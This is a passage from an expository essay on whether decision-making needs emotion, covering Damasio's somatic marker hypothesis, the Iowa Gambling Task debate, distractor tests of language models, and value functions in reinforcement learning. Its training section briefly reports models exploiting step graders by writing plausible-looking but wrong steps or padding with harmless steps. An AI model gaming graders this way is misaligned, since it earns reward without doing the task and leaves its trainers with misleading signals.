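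Silenzi distinguishes the need to select information quickly from the need to select the right information. She concludes that emotions meet the first need but are not guaranteed to meet the second. One critic she discusses, Dohrn, asks why emotions should do better than chance. Another, Wild, points out that tossing a coin, asking a friend or following a rule such as "better safe than sorry" also reduces the options.

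A defender of de Sousa can answer that emotions differ from a coin because evolution and experience have shaped them to pick out what usually matters. But if emotions are accurate because of how they were shaped, training might shape an unemotional mechanism equally well.

### How fear misdirects attention

The same mechanism can make people attend to the wrong things. Majeed gives the example of a phobia that focuses a person on signs of spiders instead of information that would serve her goals better. Someone else may have learned in childhood to react jealously to the slightest possibility of infidelity. If these responses are encapsulated, recognising that they are unwarranted won't stop them. People can still fear a neighbour's dog that they judge to be harmless.

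Any detector of rare dangers will produce false alarms, with or without emotion. Suppose a car's software recognises 99 per cent of real hazards and mistakes 1 per cent of harmless objects for hazards. If one object in 10,000 is a real hazard, the car will brake for about 100 harmless objects for every real hazard it brakes for. Seager describes an experimental Uber car whose emergency braking was so prone to false alarms that the company had disabled it. The car then hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Fear involves a similar trade-off, since making it sensitive enough to catch real dangers also makes it disrupt other activities more often.

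Fear can also fail to arise when it should, if it depends on familiar signs of danger and those signs are missing. Seager retells the story of a worker who was filling a petrol tanker with water to force out the flammable vapour. It was too dark inside to see the water level, so he lit a cigarette lighter. He presumably knew that petrol vapour burns, but vapour is invisible, and perhaps nothing he could see was frightening enough to bring that knowledge to mind.

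### Attention without emotion

Language models also have to find what is relevant, and they do it with a mechanism that engineers call attention. While processing a word, the model gives each item in the preceding text a score for how useful it is likely to be. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of item *i* = e^(score of *i*) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all items.

If one useful fact scores 4 and two irrelevant facts score 1 each, the useful fact gets 91 per cent of the weight. With twenty such irrelevant facts, it gets only 50 per cent. Real models repeat the calculation many times and can learn to give irrelevant facts much lower scores. Training adjusts the scoring to make the model's output more accurate, and none of these steps requires an emotion.

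This mechanism weakens de Sousa's paradox, which is worrying only if examining a fact takes a lot of time or computation. A language model scores every item in its input with a simple comparison, largely in parallel, and the items with the highest scores then have the most influence. But speed alone isn't enough, because learned attention can find what is relevant only if the scores are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", but this doesn't explain how a system could discover that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task.

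Seager's evidence that language models are not robust problem solvers is out of date. He cites GPT-3, a model from 2020, which solved x + 4 = 10 but gave 50,000 as the solution to x + 40,000 = 100,000. When asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. By 2026, researchers were testing models on Olympiad-level mathematics, as in *Reasoning Shift* (2026). But an irrelevant fact may still mislead a model that can solve hard problems, so researchers test for this separately.

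### Tests with irrelevant facts

Language models did poorly on early tests of ignoring irrelevant information. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes a 2023 test called GSM-IC, in which a single irrelevant sentence could substantially reduce a model's accuracy on school mathematics. A 2024 test, GSM-NoOp, added statements that sound relevant but don't change the answer.

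Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled the distractions more carefully in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* They represented each problem as a network of quantities, marked the path to the answer and attached other quantities that the solver didn't need. A program then turned the network into sentences. In one problem, the solver must find how many meat markets a campus has, but the text also includes facts about seafood supermarkets and another campus. The researchers varied the number of distractors from 1 to 15 and the number of solution steps from 2 to 5, with 100 problems for each condition.

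All six models tested did worse as the number of distractors increased. On five-step problems, the share of solutions in which every step was correct fell from 43 to 19 per cent for Grok-3-Beta and from 26 to 2 per cent for GPT-4.1. This is a strict measure, and the models' final answers held up better. But the prompts included worked examples and a summary of the relevant relationships, which should have made the task easier.

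Later models did much better on a different test. *QMFOL* (2026) used logic problems with up to 20 irrelevant rules, and 576 problems at each level. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the models:

| Irrelevant rules | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.65 | 85.94 |
| 5 | 99.31 | 82.12 |
| 10 | 98.61 | 78.99 |
| 15 | 98.78 | 76.56 |
| 20 | 98.78 | 76.56 |

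Gemini's wrong answers rose from 2 to 7 and Claude's from 81 to 135, while the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, dropped by 26 points. In a test of whether longer text alone explained Qwen's drop, the model scored 75.69 per cent, close to its 76.74 per cent without distractors. The content of the extra rules therefore seems to have caused the errors.

Size doesn't fully explain the differences between models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on a four-step deduction. Several, including one with 9 billion parameters, made no errors even with 128 irrelevant rules. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65 per cent with 64 irrelevant rules. So a system can learn to ignore a lot of irrelevant material without emotions, but not every system does.

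The kind of distraction also matters. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), distractors that resembled the question lowered accuracy more than others did and led models to reason at greater length. Longer distractors didn't lengthen the reasoning in the same way, which suggests that the models were treating similar material as useful. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), which tested distractions in images, models trained to reason step by step generally mentioned irrelevant details more often than the models they were built from, and these mentions were concentrated in wrong answers. More deliberation can therefore make a distraction more harmful, as it did for R1D1.

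These tests cover only part of the frame problem, because the problem text usually contains every fact the model needs. R1's designers never told it that the bomb's location mattered. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) comes closer to R1's situation by hiding mathematical problems in stories. Models that were strong on the abstract versions did much worse on the stories, mostly because they set up the wrong problem. This resembles Ransom's point that knowing many methods doesn't help until you recognise which problem you face.

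Training improves both abilities. Models did better on the stories after practising on similar material. Yang and colleagues found that training with many distractors made models more robust, even on problems unlike those in the training set. In *Lost in the Noise*, a training method that reduced distracted reasoning produced more accurate answers than one that rewarded only correct results.

Even if language models inherit a sense of what matters from the writing of people who have feelings, they may be able to use it without having feelings themselves, like Edelson's adviser to the hostage negotiator. Besides, the models in the distractor training improved by learning from correct solutions to artificial problems. This sort of training is harder when nobody can supply the correct solution, or when the only way to discover that a fact was relevant is to fail.

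## Choosing without emotion: the evidence from brain damage

People usually learn from a serious failure to avoid whatever led to it. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio describes a patient called Elliot who had largely lost this ability after brain damage, although he was still intelligent. His case is the best-known evidence that good decisions depend on emotion.

### Elliot

Elliot, whom clinical papers call EVR, was a prudent and responsible man until he was 35, when surgeons removed a tumour from his brain. Afterwards he had damage on both sides of the brain to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The damage was worse on the right, where it extended into the white matter below. The areas that control movement and language were intact, and so was a nearby region that memory depends on.

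At work, Elliot could still do many separate tasks, but he would do one step so thoroughly that he lost sight of the job's purpose. An office worker with this fault might spend all afternoon studying one document and never sort the rest of the pile. Elliot's employer dismissed him, and later employers did too. He began collecting junk. Despite his friends' warnings, he invested all his savings in a venture with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. His first marriage ended, then a brief second one.

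Damasio's team found no intellectual fault in Elliot, though they had expected tests to reveal one. His IQ was in the superior range. He scored 100 and 95 per cent on two tests in which he had to remember items while doing something distracting. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many people with frontal damage go on using the old rule, but Elliot completed six categories in 70 cards. He made sensible estimates of quantities he had never looked up, such as the number of giraffes in New York City. When the researchers asked whether he would steal if he were almost sure to get away with it, or what he would do with a stock after a certain month's performance, he answered much as they would have.

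These results count against the view that all problem solving requires normal emotion. Elliot could reason about unfamiliar questions and change his approach when a rule stopped working, which the walker at the fence could not do. But in these tests, someone else always chose the problem and decided when it was finished. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews more open-ended tasks, on which patients with similar damage do worse than healthy people. In a simulated search for an apartment, for example, they took longer and found fewer suitable options. They also thought of fewer workable ways to deal with an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay. A general problem solver would face many tasks like these.

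Damasio at first paid little attention to Elliot's emotions. Then he noticed that Elliot described the ruin of his life without distress, and that he himself seemed to suffer more from the story than Elliot did. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, Elliot said that subjects that had once stirred him no longer caused any reaction. Damasio summed up Elliot's condition as "to know but not to feel".

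Because the same injury had impaired both feeling and practical reason, Damasio suspected that feeling was part of how we reason. He thought feelings direct us to the part of a problem where logic can help, rather than making decisions for us. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has cited a similar patient to suggest that emotions work somewhat like a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it will turn out.

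### Somatic markers

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis, on which learned bodily signals tag options as good or bad. The proposed sequence is roughly as follows:

1. You choose something, it turns out well or badly, and the outcome produces an emotion with its bodily changes, such as a knot in the stomach.
2. Your brain learns to associate that bodily state with that kind of choice and outcome. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is essential for this.
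3. When you later consider a similar option, the brain brings back the state. It may change the body again, or it may only simulate the change, which Damasio calls an "as-if loop".
4. A bad state works as an alarm and leads you to drop the option, while a good one draws you towards it.
5. You reason about the options that remain.

You may notice the signal as a gut feeling, but the hypothesis also allows it to influence you without your noticing.

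Dropping options early can greatly reduce the number of plans to consider. Six decisions with five options each make 5⁶ = 15,625 possible plans. If markers eliminate three of the five options at every step, only 2⁶ = 64 plans remain. As with the heuristics in GPS, an eliminated option may have been part of the best plan. A chess program that discards unpromising moves gets the same benefit and runs the same risk, so the evidence for markers has to show that people actually prune options this way.

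### The Iowa Gambling Task

Elliot's doctors needed a laboratory test that he and similar patients would fail, and they found one in a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. The player wins money on every card, but some cards also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this in advance.

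| | Tempting decks (A and B) | Modest decks (C and D) |
|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $50 |
| Wins over ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
| Penalties over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result over ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

A player who drew only from the tempting decks would lose $2,500 over the whole game, and one who drew only from the modest decks would win $2,500. Within each pair, one deck has frequent small penalties and the other has rare large ones.

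In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues had healthy people and patients with prefrontal damage play the game while the researchers measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises when they sweat slightly. The researchers paused the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask the players what they knew and how they felt about it.

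Everybody's skin responded after a win or a loss. Healthy players' skin also began to respond in the five seconds before they drew from a tempting deck. According to the researchers, these players started moving towards the modest decks before they could say which decks were good. On average, they reported a hunch at about the 50th card and understood the game at about the 80th. The patients showed no such responses in advance and kept drawing from the tempting decks. Several worked out which decks were bad and chose them anyway. The researchers concluded that without unconscious biases, "overt knowledge may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior".

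Later studies have confirmed that such patients do badly at the game and that the problem persists. Researchers disagree about whether missing bodily signals are the cause.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players had known more than they volunteered. A person asked to "tell me all you know" may leave out anything that still seems uncertain. So they had 20 students play the game with the original questions and another 20 with a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the deck they would choose if they had to stick to one.

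From the estimates, the researchers could calculate what each player ought to expect from a deck:

expected result per card = win − (share of cards with a penalty × average penalty).

A player who said that a deck paid $100 a card and that one card in ten cost $1,250 had enough conscious information to avoid the deck, whether or not their hands sweated. On those figures, the deck lost an average of $25 a card (100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25).

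Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks that had given the player the best results so far. They did this because the tempting decks give better results early in the game, so a player who prefers them at that stage is responding sensibly to the evidence.

At every interruption, most players knew which decks these were. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could give figures that justified the choice. The players' answers were right more often than their choices. Maia and McClelland didn't claim that conscious knowledge caused the good choices, since the same memories might have produced the choices and the answers separately. But there was no longer any need to suppose that bodily signals distinguished the decks before the players consciously could.

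They also questioned what the skin responses meant. The tempting decks lose money, but their results also vary more, so people may sweat because they are uncertain. Tomb and colleagues had separated these possibilities by changing the game so that the good decks varied more. Players then showed larger skin responses before choosing the good decks, which they preferred. Damasio's side suggested that these responses were positive markers, whereas those in the original game were negative. Even if so, a rise in sweating that can mean either "avoid this" or "take this" can't guide a choice by itself. Some other signal would have to distinguish the two, and Maia and McClelland noted that nobody had yet measured one.

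Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their critics had misunderstood the hypothesis, which is that an emotional signal helps people decide, whether or not they are conscious of the facts. On this view, the most important finding is that some patients know which decks are bad and still choose them. They argued that if skin responses merely reflected knowledge, these patients would have them, but they don't.

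Maia and McClelland had suggested an answer in their original paper. The damage might cut the connections that lead from knowledge to both choices and bodily responses. The patient would then know the facts, choose badly and fail to sweat, even if sweating never influenced anyone's choices.

The reply also argued that the skin responses began too early for knowledge to explain them. Maia and McClelland (2005) found in their own data that by the 50th card at least 80 per cent of players knew, on every measure, that the $50 decks were better. The 1997 study had no statistically significant evidence of larger responses to the tempting decks before that point. So that study's most striking claim, that healthy players make good choices before they know why, has little support. The claim that emotion helps people act on what they know is harder to dismiss, and it depends mainly on the evidence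 from patients.

### Why the patients keep losing

One of the tempting decks pays $100 on every card, but the tenth card also carries a $1,250 penalty, so the player is $900 ahead after nine cards and $250 behind after ten. To do well, the player has to abandon a choice that used to be rewarding. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and patients with ventromedial damage are often poor at it even in much simpler tasks. In one experiment by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to this part of the frontal lobes could report that touching a certain pattern on a screen now lost them points, but they kept touching it.

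Fellows and Farah tested whether this explained the patients' poor results at cards. They rearranged the cards so that the tempting decks no longer looked best at the start, and left everything else unchanged. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy players. If they had simply lacked the bodily signals that identify bad decks, they should have done badly on this version too.

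Persisting with a choice that has stopped working is a logical trap, so this explanation makes the patients more relevant to general problem solving. They seem unable to use the knowledge that a choice has gone bad to choose differently. Damasio and his colleagues accept that some of the patients have this difficulty but say that the somatic marker hypothesis explains it. A person needs a stop signal to drop a response that used to work, and Bechara and colleagues argue that this signal is a somatic marker.

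Maia and McClelland reply that the signal probably doesn't involve the body. The ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, and damage to the part of the striatum that receives these connections also impairs reversal learning. Sending the signal through the body would be noisy and inefficient. If they are right, the stop signal could be an emotion-like regulator that needs neither a bodily change nor a feeling.

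Reversal learning may not fully explain the patients' choices. Bechara and colleagues note that many patients, including Elliot, do very well on the Wisconsin test, which requires switching from sorting by colour to sorting by shape. Maia and McClelland reply that this kind of switching depends on a different part of the frontal lobes. Like healthy players, the patients also leave a tempting deck after a loss, but they return to it sooner and more often. One mathematical analysis suggested that they rely on the most recent outcome instead of all the outcomes so far. A player who judged the deck with the rare $1,250 penalty only by its latest card would rate it as good after nine cards out of ten.

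The damage also affects how people value things. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients who prefer item A to item B, and B to C, but don't reliably prefer A to C. In another study, patients kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. Problems like these could impair decisions even in someone with normal emotions.

It isn't clear that most of these patients have lost their feelings. In one study that Schneider and Koenigs review, patients reported a sharp drop in negative emotions. In another, patients responded normally when researchers tried to change their mood, and were generally more negative than other people. Irritability and a low tolerance of frustration are common after such injuries. Proponents of Damasio's view have suggested that the damage mainly affects emotions about anticipated events, not current ones. This would fit players who sweat after a loss but not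 before a risky choice, but it would also mean that the patients are poor examples of minds without emotion.

### An investment game that rewards indifference

Damasio never claimed that emotion always helps. He tells of a patient with ventromedial damage who was driving on an icy road. Other drivers panicked, braked and skidded, but the patient calmly remembered not to brake and drove on safely. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a game to test whether such patients might have an advantage more generally.

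Each player started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round, the player could keep a dollar or invest it on a coin toss. An investor lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails, so each invested dollar returned $1.25 on average. A player who invested every time had about a 13 per cent chance of ending with less than $20.

Fifteen patients had damage in areas involved in emotion: the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala, or the right insular or somatosensory cortex. The researchers compared them with 19 healthy people and 7 patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

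| | Damage to emotion areas | Healthy players | Other brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Rounds invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

Part of the difference in earnings was luck. Each investment adds 25 cents on average, so a player who invests in 83.7 per cent of the rounds should expect to finish with about $24.19, and one who invests in 57.6 per cent with about $22.88. The expected gap is $1.31, less than half the actual gap of $2.90. The investment rates differ clearly and are therefore better evidence than the earnings. All the groups invested often at first, but the healthy players and the patients with other damage became more cautious as the game went on, especially after losing.

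The patients with emotion-related damage had all done badly at the Iowa Gambling Task. Not being put off by losses could explain both results, because it helps a player when the risky option is always the better one and hurts when that option looks better but is worse. Players of the investment game are also told the odds at the start, and the odds never change, so they have nothing to learn from a loss, whereas players of the Iowa game need their losses to learn which choices are bad. Shiv and colleagues offer a similar possible explanation, that their players knew the probabilities and players of the Iowa game do not.

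The result refutes the idea that damage to emotion always makes decisions worse. Damasio had expected exceptions, so it doesn't refute him. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Baba Shiv*, an article about the study, Shiv stresses that such injuries harm people's lives in other ways. Together, the two games suggest that designers should make a machine's response to losses depend on whether the losses carry information, because a fixed level of caution would be wrong in one game or the other.

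### Two losses from one injury

Sloman's objection to inferring a need for emotion from such patients would apply even if every patient had lost all feeling. In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) suggests that the damage may have disabled a mechanism for controlling attention that people need both to manage their own thinking and to have certain complex emotions, such as humiliation or infatuation.

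He compares this to a computer that runs several programs at once. If it has too little memory, it can start "thrashing", which means it spends more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. Damage that limited the computer to one program at a time would prevent thrashing, but it would also remove the benefits of running several programs. Losing those benefits would not show that the computer had needed thrashing to be useful.

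The analogy shows that the inference is invalid, but it doesn't establish Sloman's view that emotions are by-products, like thrashing. The evidence from the patients doesn't establish it either, because we would expect to see injuries that remove two abilities together whether one depends on the other or both depend on something else. Sloman accepts that some emotions have important biological functions. He also agrees that people and machines need quick pattern recognition to choose which possibilities to explore, but he says it can work without producing any emotion.

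The skin measurements were in effect an attempt to solve this problem by finding a signal that occurs after a person considers an option and before they choose. Damasio would have much stronger evidence if the signal reliably came first and if blocking it impaired the choice while leaving knowledge and valuation intact. The Iowa experiments observed the signal but didn't block it. Maia and McClelland mention research on the amygdala that comes closer to separating bodily reactions from choice. One part of the amygdala controls bodily and reflex reactions, while another controls learned actions, which suggests that learned choices may not depend on the bodily reactions.

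In a review of the hypothesis, Dunn and Lawrence write that the evidence for it comes largely from the Iowa Gambling Task. Bechara and colleagues disagree and say the main evidence is that patients with intact intelligence and impaired emotions make bad decisions. But Sloman's objection applies most strongly to that evidence.

### The same game with language models

A machine can win the Iowa game without anything like a somatic marker. A short program could draw ten cards from each deck and break even, losing $500 on the two bad decks and winning $500 on the two good ones. It could then compare the averages and draw the remaining 60 cards from a good deck, for a profit of 60 × $25 = $1,500. People find it hard to keep such exact records in their heads, and a vague feeling about each deck may be their substitute, one that is, in Scheutz's terms, better than nothing.

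Language models are a more interesting test because nobody programs them to keep averages for this game. In July 2026, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, had four small models play it: GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each model controlled three types of agent:

- A Query agent saw a list of its past choices and results before each new choice.
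- A ReAct agent wrote a short piece of reasoning before it acted.
- A Reflexion agent also kept brief notes on strategy and revised them as it played.

The researchers ran each configuration with 18 random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the chance events in a run. They scored each agent by subtracting its bad choices from its good ones.

To induce an emotion, the researchers asked the model to imagine a scene that would make it happy, sad, angry or anxious, and to describe the scene without naming the emotion. One model wrote about a friend who worked hard for months, then lost a job to somebody who had never contributed anything. The researchers then put the scene into the conversation as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling, and started the game. In a sample of 80 scenes, human readers identified the intended emotion about 95 per cent of the time. This shows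 that the text was clearly emotional, but not that the model was in an emotional state while it played.

With no induced emotion, some agents learned well and others learned nothing. Agent design and the choice of model both mattered. The Reflexion agent using GPT-oss-20b made about 8 good choices in its first 20 rounds and 16 in the next 20. The ReAct agent using Qwen2.5-7B drew equally often from good and bad decks in every neutral run over the same 40 rounds.

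On average, induced emotion had no significant effect on the agents' decisions, whereas earlier experiments had found that mood affects how people play. The researchers concentrated on anger, which was the most distinct emotion in the models' output. They compared angry and neutral agents on four measures for each of the 12 combinations of model and agent. Of these 48 comparisons, 2 were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. But the study could have missed moderate effects. For the Reflexion agents, it could reliably detect only changes of about three or four choices or more in a block of 20.

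Anger did appear to matter in some conditions. Among Reflexion agents using GPT-oss-20b that chose badly in the first 20 rounds, the angry ones recovered less in the next 20 than the neutral ones. They responded less to penalties, somewhat like the patients. Anger also made the Query agents based on the two Qwen models try fewer decks at the start. With Qwen2.5-7B, the agent settled on one deck about 11 rounds sooner. With GPT-oss-20b, however, anger made the Query agent explore more and settle later, and these changes didn't consistently lead to better or worse results. Ho and colleagues looked for these effects after finding no general pattern, so other researchers should replicate them before anyone relies on them.

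The study is weak evidence about whether good decisions need emotion, because it added an emotion instead of removing one. The emotion, anger about a friend's dismissal, also had nothing to do with the cards. A somatic marker is a reaction to a particular deck that a player learns by losing money on it, so Damasio's hypothesis doesn't predict that unrelated anger would improve anybody's play.

The neutral agents are more relevant to whether emotion is needed. Some of them learned to avoid the bad decks from a written record of wins and losses, with no body and no induced emotion. This is good evidence that the game doesn't require bodily signals, but weaker evidence about open-ended decisions like those that ruined Elliot, because the agents were told that some decks were worse than others and that they should avoid the bad ones. Neutral agents may also have internal states that work like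 emotions. Suppressing a model's emotion vectors, the directions in its internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts, would be the nearest equivalent of Elliot's injury. Researchers could then test whether the model still learns to leave a losing deck.

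## Judging progress before the outcome is known

A card player gets a result after every card, but many tasks give no result until they end. People still have some sense of how such a task is going. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested that emotions help supply this sense (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

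Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man stayed articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. When Patel asked what the machine learning equivalent of emotion would be, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing", meaning an estimate of how a task will turn out. He thought emotions might modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution hardcoded, and that people might need this to be effective in the world.

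He qualified this a good deal. He thought pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, might supply the same thing, though he didn't think this was obvious. He also said that a system can do everything without a value function that it can do with one, "just more slowly". He considered it a more fundamental weakness that models generalise far worse than people do. So his claim is mainly about efficiency, and it is closer to the view that problem solvers with limited time need emotions than to the view that all problem solvers do.

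### The value of a position

Sutskever's example is a chess player who loses a piece. She doesn't have to finish the game to know she has just made a mistake.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward. The value of a state is the total reward that the program can expect from that point on. If a win at chess earns 1 and a loss earns 0, and we ignore draws, the value of a position is the probability of winning from it. The program doesn't know this probability, so it makes an estimate and corrects it after each move using the temporal-difference error:

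δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current state, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next one, r is any reward received in between, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the player puts her chance of winning at 0.60, overlooks a threat and loses a knight, which lowers her estimate to 0.25. The game isn't over, so r is 0. With γ = 1,

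δ = 0 + 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35.

The negative error makes her less likely to play that move in similar positions. It also lowers her estimate of the position before the mistake. If she corrects estimates by a tenth of the error, that estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.565. In later games, she will also rate a move that leads to that position slightly lower, so the correction gradually reaches earlier moves.

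Suppose her opponent then makes a worse mistake and she wins. If she learned only from the result, she would give credit to every move, including the one that lost the knight. With a value function, her estimate might start at 0.50, rise to 0.60, fall to 0.25 and end at 1 when she wins. The errors for these stretches are +0.10, −0.35 and +0.75, which add up to 0.50, the final result minus the first estimate. The value function leaves the total credit unchanged but distributes it among the moves more sensibly.

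Sutskever applied the same idea to mathematics and programming. A solver that spends a thousand steps on an approach and finds it unpromising can learn at once that choosing the approach was a mistake, without producing an answer. He thinks this is also how teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. They can tell right away how badly they are driving, even without a teacher who scores every turn.

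### Training on the finished answer

Most reasoning models, language models that work through a problem before answering, learn in a cruder way. A model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution. A grader then scores the solution, and the training method applies that score to every step.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach popular. For its R1 model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its inventors had designed to be simpler and cheaper than the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each partial answer. GRPO has no critic. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the method compares each attempt with the others:

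advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every word in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so a good first step in a wrong solution is penalized as much as the error that ruined it. If all eight attempts fail, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from them.

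The group average is a rough value estimate, since it suggests that the model has a one-in-four chance of solving the problem from the start. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that GRPO implicitly computes a quantity like a value. So even a method without a critic has a rough estimate of the model's chances at the start, but none for the middle of an attempt.

DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which grade individual steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the developers gave them up because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning, to judge whether a step was correct, and to stop the model from exploiting the grader. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model does this by learning to write steps that look correct to the grader but aren't. DeepSeek also dropped a search method that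 relied on a detailed value model, because the value model was too hard to train. When Patel raised this difficulty, Sutskever said it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning".

A step grader scores whether a step is correct, while a critic estimates how likely this particular model is to succeed from that point. These can differ because a weak solver may still have little chance after a correct step. If a grader gives 0.1 points for each acceptable step, a model can get 2 points by adding twenty harmless steps, which is more than the 1 point for a correct answer. If the reward is instead the change in an accurate critic's estimate, steps that leave the model's chances unchanged add nothing.

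### Whether a critic is worth its cost

A critic helps only if its estimates are accurate. *TPPO* (2026) gives examples in which a critic predicted that a step had improved a solution's chances of success when it had reduced them, or the reverse. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), Shan, Zhong and colleagues trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were hardly more accurate. An ordinary critic reads a partial solution and produces a number in a single pass. The researchers suspected that this allows too little computation, so they built a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10.

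In one example, the new critic put the chance of success at 0.6 after a correct start, then at 0.1 after the solver wrongly dismissed a valid solution. Accurate estimates required knowledge of the solver as well as of mathematics. GPT-5's error was still about two and a half times that of the trained critic, even when Shan and colleagues told GPT-5 the solver's size and average success rate.

Two other studies compared training with and without critics on longer tasks. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used a critic so that a model could learn from one attempt at each problem instead of a group. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. These are some of the results:

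| Study | Task | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Average of six mathematics tests | 50.2% correct | 50.4% with an ordinary critic, 51.9% with a reasoning critic |
| Hou and colleagues | AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 93.5% correct | 97.3% correct |
| Hou and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 27.0% solved | 29.8% solved |
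| Wei and colleagues | Command-line tasks, small budget | 342 GPU-hours | 91 GPU-hours for similar accuracy |
| Wei and colleagues | Command-line tasks, large budget | Similar accuracy for 18–29% less computing | Higher cost |

The gains in accuracy are modest. A standard critic roughly doubles the memory needed for training, and the reasoning critic needs about 2.1 times as much computation per round as ordinary PPO.

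Wei and colleagues explain why a critic helps most when attempts are scarce. Each round of training should change the model in the direction that improves it fastest. They approximate how closely the actual change matches that direction as

match ≈ c ÷ √(1 + ν/B),

where B is the number of attempts in the round, ν measures how much luck affects the result, and c is the best match that the method could reach with unlimited attempts. A critic typically reduces ν, because it depends less on the luck of each outcome. But its own mistakes reduce c, and more attempts can't correct them.

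Suppose a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and one without has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 10 attempts, their matches are 0.24 and 0.16, so the critic helps. With 1,000 attempts, they are 0.76 and 0.85, so the critic hurts. The matches are equal at about 433 attempts.

A critic's midway estimates are more useful when the outcome is further off. In one simulation, a program had to control a pendulum, and the critic-based method relied heavily on its critic's estimates. The method without a critic was ahead even with 4 attempts per round when each attempt lasted 5 actions, but when each lasted 200 actions, that method took the lead only at 65,536 attempts per round.

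These results largely support Sutskever's remark that a system can manage without a value function but learns more slowly. But they don't show how well a system can judge its own progress, because Wei and colleagues gave their critics information that they hid from the model, such as the correct answer or the tests that would grade the work. A person halfway through a problem doesn't have the correct answer to check against. The figures for command-line tasks also come from only one training run per setting.

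The results of Hou and colleagues may depend on how much they trained the critic beforehand. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced their method without the closed-source value model it started from. GRPO then did better on reasoning problems, but the method with a critic still did better on tasks where the model acts over many turns.

Value functions have become more common since the interview, but they aren't yet standard. Sutskever said then that they didn't play a very prominent role and that he fully expected people to use them in the future. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, later switched from GRPO to PPO for GLM-5.2. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the model's tasks ran so long that the developers split each attempt into pieces, which made group averages hard to use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company scaled up the same recipe for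 the next model.

However, in September 2026 *Unlocking the Critic* still described the group average as the usual replacement for a value network, and in November Wei and colleagues wrote that open-source developers had largely abandoned critics. Learning from single attempts doesn't require a critic either. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared each attempt with the average for a batch of different problems, and training stayed stable for 6,000 updates.

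### Simple signals and hunger

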